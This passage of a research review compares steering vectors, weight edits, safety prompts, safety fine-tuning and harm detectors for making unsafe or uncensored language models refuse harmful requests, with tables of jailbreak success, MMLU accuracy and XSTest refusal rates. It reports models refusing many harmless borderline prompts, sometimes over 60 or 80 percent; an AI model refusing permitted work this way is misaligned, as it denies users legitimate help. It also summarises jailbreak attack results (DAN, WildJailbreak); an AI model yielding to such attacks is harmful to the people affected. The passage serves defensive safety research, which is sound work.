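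The tradeoff between over-refusal and safety is sometimes milder. In Nguyen and colleagues' preference-trained Gemma model, steering away from refusal lowered XSTest refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%, while jailbreak success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In their supervised Qwen 3 8B model, XSTest refusals fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, and jailbreak success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. MMLU accuracy hardly changed in Gemma and rose by two points in Qwen, so a tester who relied on MMLU would have missed the large drop in over-refusal in both models.

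All of these models had safety training, and its protection against jailbreaks may be more or less fragile than a steering repair's. Either way, the tester should repeat the jailbreak tests as well as the direct ones after any adjustment to reduce over-refusal. With a gated repair, moving the gate's boundary may be better than adding another vector, but moving it can also let jailbreaks through.

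### Choosing a strength from a plot

Steering strength is easier to choose from a plot than from a single score. At each strength, the experimenter measures refusal of harmful requests and the three side effects, then plots each side effect on its own graph. Refusal goes on the horizontal axis and the side effect on the vertical axis, with each point labelled by its strength.

Nguyen and colleagues' results for the supervised Qwen 3 8B can be plotted on one such graph, with jailbreak success in place of refusal. They steered the "recognition" layers, where the refusal direction is longest relative to the activations, and the "execution" layers, where swapping in activations from a different prompt changes refusal the most.

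| Strength | Recognition layers: jailbreak success | Recognition layers: MMLU | Execution layers: jailbreak success | Execution layers: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 59.0% | 31.2% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 57.5% | 32.8% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 59.5% | 29.6% | 57.5% |
| 15 | 10.8% | 48.5% | 26.0% | 57.5% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% |

The graph shows that the recognition layers are the better choice. At a strength of 10, they already give lower jailbreak success than the execution layers do at 20, with no loss of accuracy. Comparing the two only at 20 would make the recognition layers look worse, because their accuracy has almost halved by then. Past 10, their curve bends sharply, and a small further drop in jailbreak success comes with a large loss of accuracy. The best strength is usually just before such a bend, so the experimenter should test more strengths around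 it, here between 10 and 15.

This graph alone would still not justify a strength of 10. The unsteered model already refused more than 60% of harmless XSTest prompts, and steering towards refusal would presumably raise that rate. The paper doesn't report XSTest results for steering in this direction, and those results might rule out that strength.

Small differences between points may be noise. At a strength of 0 the formula adds nothing, so two runs should agree, yet the preference-trained Qwen model scored 49.5% on MMLU in one set of runs and 57.0% in the other. The researchers note that installing the steering code can change the results, and that each figure comes from a single run. Running the zero-strength case at least twice shows how large a difference must be to count as more than noise.

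Setting the limits before looking at the results also helps. For a homework helper, refusing 5% of borderline requests might be acceptable but any loss in mathematics might not, while a medical model might need a much lower limit on refusals of borderline medical questions. The experimenter then picks the strength that gives the most refusal of harmful requests within all the limits, and tests it again on prompts that weren't used to choose it. In a gated repair, each position of the gate's boundary gives a different set of curves, so two or three positions are worth plotting. If no point on any curve satisfies the limits, the experimenter needs a better direction or a better gate.

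## Steering compared with retraining, prompting and starting from a safe model

Someone with an unsafe model could also write a safety prompt, add safety examples to the training data, put a harm detector in front of the model, or switch to a model that already refuses harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested several of these alternatives on their finance, medicine and mathematics models, using the same attacks and judge as for steering.

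### Prompts, safety examples and a safer starting point

Two of the alternatives were prompts. Self-Reminder places instructions that discourage harmful content before and after the user's request, and Goal Priority adds an instruction to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The third added 100 safety examples to the specialist training data, each pairing a harmful instruction from the MaliciousInstruct collection with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5. The fourth fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 7B Chat, instead of the base model, on the specialist data.

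| Version | Finance: jailbreak success | Finance: accuracy | Medicine: jailbreak success | Medicine: accuracy | Mathematics: jailbreak success | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 48.2% | 92.9% | 21.4% | 42.7% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 34.8% | 92.8% | 25.8% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 38.0% |
| Goal Priority | 25.8% | 92.4% | 13.6% | 43.8% | 4.2% | 39.3% |
| 100 safety examples | 13.4% | 92.9% | 0.6% | 40.1% | 14.0% | 36.7% |
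| Fine-tuned from the chat model | 1.0% | 93.7% | 1.4% | 40.6% | 2.6% | 36.8% |
| Gated steering | 0.2% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 42.7% | 0.0% | 39.0% |

Prompting was the weakest repair. Models still gave harmful answers to between 14.9% and 29.2% of direct harmful requests with Self-Reminder, and to between 7.5% and 21.3% with Goal Priority. Self-Reminder also made the medical model slightly easier to jailbreak.

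Adding 100 safety examples worked much better on direct requests, where attack success fell to 0.7% or less in all three models. But about one jailbreak in seven still worked on the finance and mathematics models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the training examples. A set that included jailbreaks might have done better, but they did not test one.

Fine-tuning the chat model left 5, 7 and 13 successful jailbreaks out of 500, compared with 1, 0 and 0 for steering. Steering did best, but the gap is small, and both sets of results come from the same 10 templates.

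Both training alternatives lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 2.6 points in medicine and mathematics. Wang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, the loss of ability that can accompany safety training. The medical and mathematics tests have about 1,300 questions each, so the standard error of a difference between two models is roughly two points. Any one of these losses could be chance, though accuracy fell in all four comparisons. The finance model's accuracy did not fall with the safety examples, and it rose 0.8 points with the safer starting point.

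The steering vectors came from Llama 2 7B Chat, so anyone able to repair a model this way could also have started from the chat model. A team that hasn't yet trained its specialist model would need no extra compute to start there, and would get nearly all of the protection without special software. Steering is more attractive for a specialist model that already exists, particularly if its owner no longer has the training data.

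Starting from a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe result, because fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Wang and colleagues' chat-based models complied with fewer than 1% of direct harmful requests. But when Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on general instructions, the share of harmful requests it refused fell below 83%. That share was 95.5% with SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts some of the weight changes to a subspace associated with safety, and 100.0% when they made the ROSI weight edit before using SafeLoRA.

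### Leaving a safety prompt in place

Prompts worked poorly on models tuned from a base model, but they may work better on uncensored assistants. Base models respond to prompts unpredictably, though Pythia 12B refused every harmful request after a short description of an assistant. *ALIGNBEAM*, which proposes another way of making specialist models safer, is therefore too sweeping when it states that base models ignore safety prompts.

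The Dolphin models are built to follow a system prompt. According to the model card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, the system owner sets the prompt and decides the alignment. The makers therefore expect an owner who wants refusals to ask for them in the prompt.

Abu Shairah and colleagues used such a prompt only while measuring directions. They report no results for unedited Dolphin models with the prompt left in, which would be the most useful comparison for someone running one of these models. If the prompt alone worked as well as the edit, the owner of a private service would have little reason to edit the weights. Someone publishing the model would still have a reason to edit them, because users can delete a system prompt much more easily than they can undo a weight edit.

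A prompt also makes every request longer. When Wang and colleagues tested the image-and-text model LLaVA, the long Goal Priority instructions slowed it severely, while steering barely affected its speed.

### What the vector adds to a harm detector

Wang and colleagues say that a simpler version of their method, which returns a fixed refusal message when the gate opens, has a similar effect to steering, but they give no figures.

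Their other results show that a fixed message must be about as safe as steering. The unrepaired finance model gave harmful answers to 175 of the 456 direct requests (38.4%), and the repaired model gave none. If the gate had stayed closed for any of those 175 requests, the activations would have been unchanged and greedy decoding would have produced the same harmful answer. The gate must therefore have opened for all 175, so a fixed message would have prevented those harmful answers too. By the same reasoning, the gate missed at most one of the 241 jailbreaks that had worked on the unrepaired model.

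If one gate controls every layer and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a fixed refusal is at least as safe as steering behind the same gate, because the refusal message is harmless. Steering is therefore worth using only if it has some benefit other than safety.

Wang and colleagues answer that a steered refusal also gives a reason. Their examples partly support this. One steered model declines to write ransomware because it is illegal. Another declines to explain insider trading and then describes how a company can prevent it, which is more helpful than a stock refusal. But a third responds that it "will not violate my training data", which doesn't explain the refusal.

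Other steered models give less explanation. *ALTSTEER* found that steering methods often produced short stock refusals in the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model offered an alternative in 24.5% of its responses to harmful prompts without steering, and in 21.9% with conditional activation steering, the angle-gated method. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the figures were 89.8% without steering and 70.6% with it. The model seems to largely determine how informative a steered refusal is, and an unsafe model may have had little training in explaining refusals.

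*ALTSTEER* adds a second vector to try to improve the explanations, computed by contrasting refusals that give a reason and a safe alternative with bare refusals. It starts with a strong push towards refusal, then weakens that push and strengthens the second vector as the answer continues. This raised the share of Llama's responses with an alternative to 74.6%, but 18.0% of those alternatives were unsafe. That is about 13 unsafe alternatives per 100 harmful prompts, compared with about 2 without steering. According to the paper, software that detects a refusal and rewrites it may give better responses, if the operator can run a second round of generation.

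An operator with an aligned sibling can also send flagged requests to the sibling and return its answer. The sibling would refuse harmful requests in its own words. It would also answer many of the harmless requests that the detector flagged by mistake, whereas a fixed message would refuse all of them. A steered model would probably answer fewer of these harmless requests, since constant steering made most of Lee and colleagues' models refuse over 80% of harmless prompts. However, using the sibling requires the operator to keep two models available.

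*ALIGNBEAM* mixes an aligned model's next-token probabilities with the specialist's. It converts the aligned model's token to text and then into the specialist's tokens, so the two models can have different vocabularies. They can also have different hidden sizes, because the method doesn't combine their activations. This could help when no suitable sibling exists for steering, but the second model, though small, has to run for every token.

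Any method that uses a detector is limited by the harmful requests the detector misses. *ALTSTEER*'s gate, which was set up to avoid false alarms, caught 76.5% of harmful prompts in Llama. A safety-trained model may refuse the rest by itself, but an unsafe model would answer many of them. A separate classifier might catch more, particularly if the unsafe model's own activations don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones well.

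A model published for others to run can't rely on a detector or a gate, so the fair comparison there is between the ROSI edit and a model trained to refuse.

### The same edit on safe and uncensored models

Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI to nine safety-trained chat models and the four Dolphin models. The edit raised the safety-trained models' harm refusal rates to between 92.7% and 100%, and lowered the success of DAN, the role-play collection, in every model where DAN had worked at all. Three of the Dolphin models have a safety-trained counterpart of the same family and size. The table gives attack success before and after the edit.

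| Model | DAN: safety-trained | DAN: Dolphin | WildJailbreak: safety-trained | WildJailbreak: Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3% → 0.0% | 90.3% → 65.7% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 98.5% → 88.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.7% → 6.7% | 90.3% → 44.0% | 93.7% → 61.5% | 96.7% → 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% → 0.0% | 90.3% → 82.3% | 14.8% → 1.8% | 94.0% → 82.8% |

For the two Llama pairs, switching to the safe model works far better than repairing the unsafe one. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 0.3% of the DAN prompts, compared with 82.3% for the repaired Dolphin model.

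In the Qwen pair, however, the repaired Dolphin model resisted DAN and WildJailbreak better than the unedited Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct did. It also did better on WildGuardTest's disguised prompts, with an attack success rate of 27.3% compared with Qwen's 37.4%. It did worse on HarmBench, at 20.9% compared with 12.5%, and refused slightly fewer direct harmful requests. It is therefore worth testing a replacement model before switching to it, because safety-trained models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks.

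In the Qwen pair, the edit lowered DAN's success rate by nearly the same amount in both models, 46.0 and 46.3 points. It stopped 87% of the attacks that had worked on the safety-trained model and 51% of those that had worked on Dolphin. One explanation is that trained refusal and the added push work together. In the earlier example, a model refuses when its readiness is above 2. A role-play request left an unsafe model at −1, so a push of 1 was too weak to make it refuse. Safety training might leave the model at 1.5 on the same request, and a push of 1 would then make it refuse.

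If so, an edit too weak to repair an unsafe model may still be worth adding to a safe one. Similarly, Abu Shairah and colleagues present ROSI as a complement to other defences, not as a standalone protection against jailbreaks.

Comparing these pairs can't prove this explanation, because the models in each pair differ in more than safety training. Before the edit, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.0% on MMLU and its Dolphin counterpart scored 59.0%. The 1B models scored 46.0% and 35.3%, though the two Qwen models were within a point of each other. Dolphin's training also encourages it to accept any rules the system owner sets, which might itself make role-play attacks more effective. The researchers also measured the Dolphin directions with an elicitation prompt, which they didn't need for the safety-trained models.

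A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same instructions, adding safety examples for only one copy. Both would then be steered along the same direction at the same strength. If steering stopped a larger share of attacks in the copy with safety examples, the difference could be attributed to the safety training.

### What safety training achieves from a base model

Training a base model to refuse doesn't automatically make it a well-behaved assistant either. Nguyen and colleagues compared three base models before and after three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with reasoning, and preference optimisation.

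The table shows attack success on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which mixes direct requests with role play, encoded text and other disguises. The last column gives refusals of 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
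| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | Preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | Preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | Preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

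In Llama, ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by less than 8 points and made the model refuse more than half of the harmless borderline prompts. Preference optimisation gave the best protection against both collections of attacks, but the model still refused about a third of the XSTest prompts. Reasoning worked unusually well in Gemma, which then refused almost no harmless prompts, although more than a third of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded. The model also had to write out its reasoning before answering, which makes every answer slower and more expensive.

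The preference-trained models seem to have had more safety data than the models trained by other methods, which could account for some of their advantage. Preference training needs pairs of answers, and matching the 4,000 safety prompts to the original BeaverTails dataset to get those pairs produced 11,179 training prompts.

Steering can be added to this training. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, the strongest steering lowered WildJailbreak attack success from 36.0% to 17.2% on a smaller sample, while MMLU accuracy barely changed. That rate was still far higher than with preference optimisation alone. Steering the preference-trained Gemma lowered attack success only from 3.2% to 2.8%, since few attacks succeeded before steering.

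A developer's released chat model may be a better choice than repairing a base model or training one yourself. *ALTSTEER* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 93.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, so it refused at most 6.4%. Nguyen and colleagues' three versions of the same base model refused between 34.4% and 59.6%. The scoring methods differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The three versions also scored not much better than guessing on MMLU.

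### The case for steering

Steering best suits a working specialist model whose owner can't easily retrain it. Measuring the vectors takes few prompts and no written answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the repair kept the models' specialist accuracy and stopped more jailbreaks than any alternative. If the model starts refusing legitimate work, the owner can lower the steering strength or move the gate's boundary and test again the same day. Steering also worked on LLaVA, with no need to repeat its training on images.

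These advantages over training are smaller than they first appear. Training can also work with little data, as the 100 safety examples showed, and with modest hardware. Nguyen and colleagues trained all their models on a single 80 GB graphics processor. Training is also reversible if the owner keeps the old weights. The clearest practical difference is that the owner can adjust a steered model by changing a setting, without another training run. Either way, the owner has to repeat the safety and side-effect tests, which may take longer than the adjustment.

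Steering also has drawbacks. The operator needs access to the model's activations and software that can change them, and steering too strongly can damage the model's general ability.

### The case for training

Training can teach a model which requests to refuse and how to answer the others, so the model doesn't need a gate to tell them apart. The changes are stored in the weights, and the model runs on ordinary software. In the Llama pairs, developers' safety training gave far more protection against jailbreaks than the edit gave Dolphin. The most successful steering vectors also depended on safety training, because they came from a safety-trained model.

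For a new project, the sensible first choice is therefore a released chat model that passes the necessary safety tests. If the project needs a specialist model, the team can fine-tune that chat model with some safety examples in the training data, then check whether it still refuses harmful requests. The team can then add steering as an extra safeguard.

The owner of an existing specialist model on a private server could start with a detector and a fixed reply, then add the vector if users need explanations or if it lets the model answer enough of the harmless requests that the detector flags by mistake. For an uncensored model, the choice depends on why the project uses it. Many developers seem to choose Dolphin because it is easy to install, and they could switch to a safety-trained model with little loss. Others need answers that a standard chat model refuses to give, such as summaries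 of violent court records. They have more reason to keep the uncensored model and add a narrow repair, but they would need to include that legitimate work in the tests for over-refusal.
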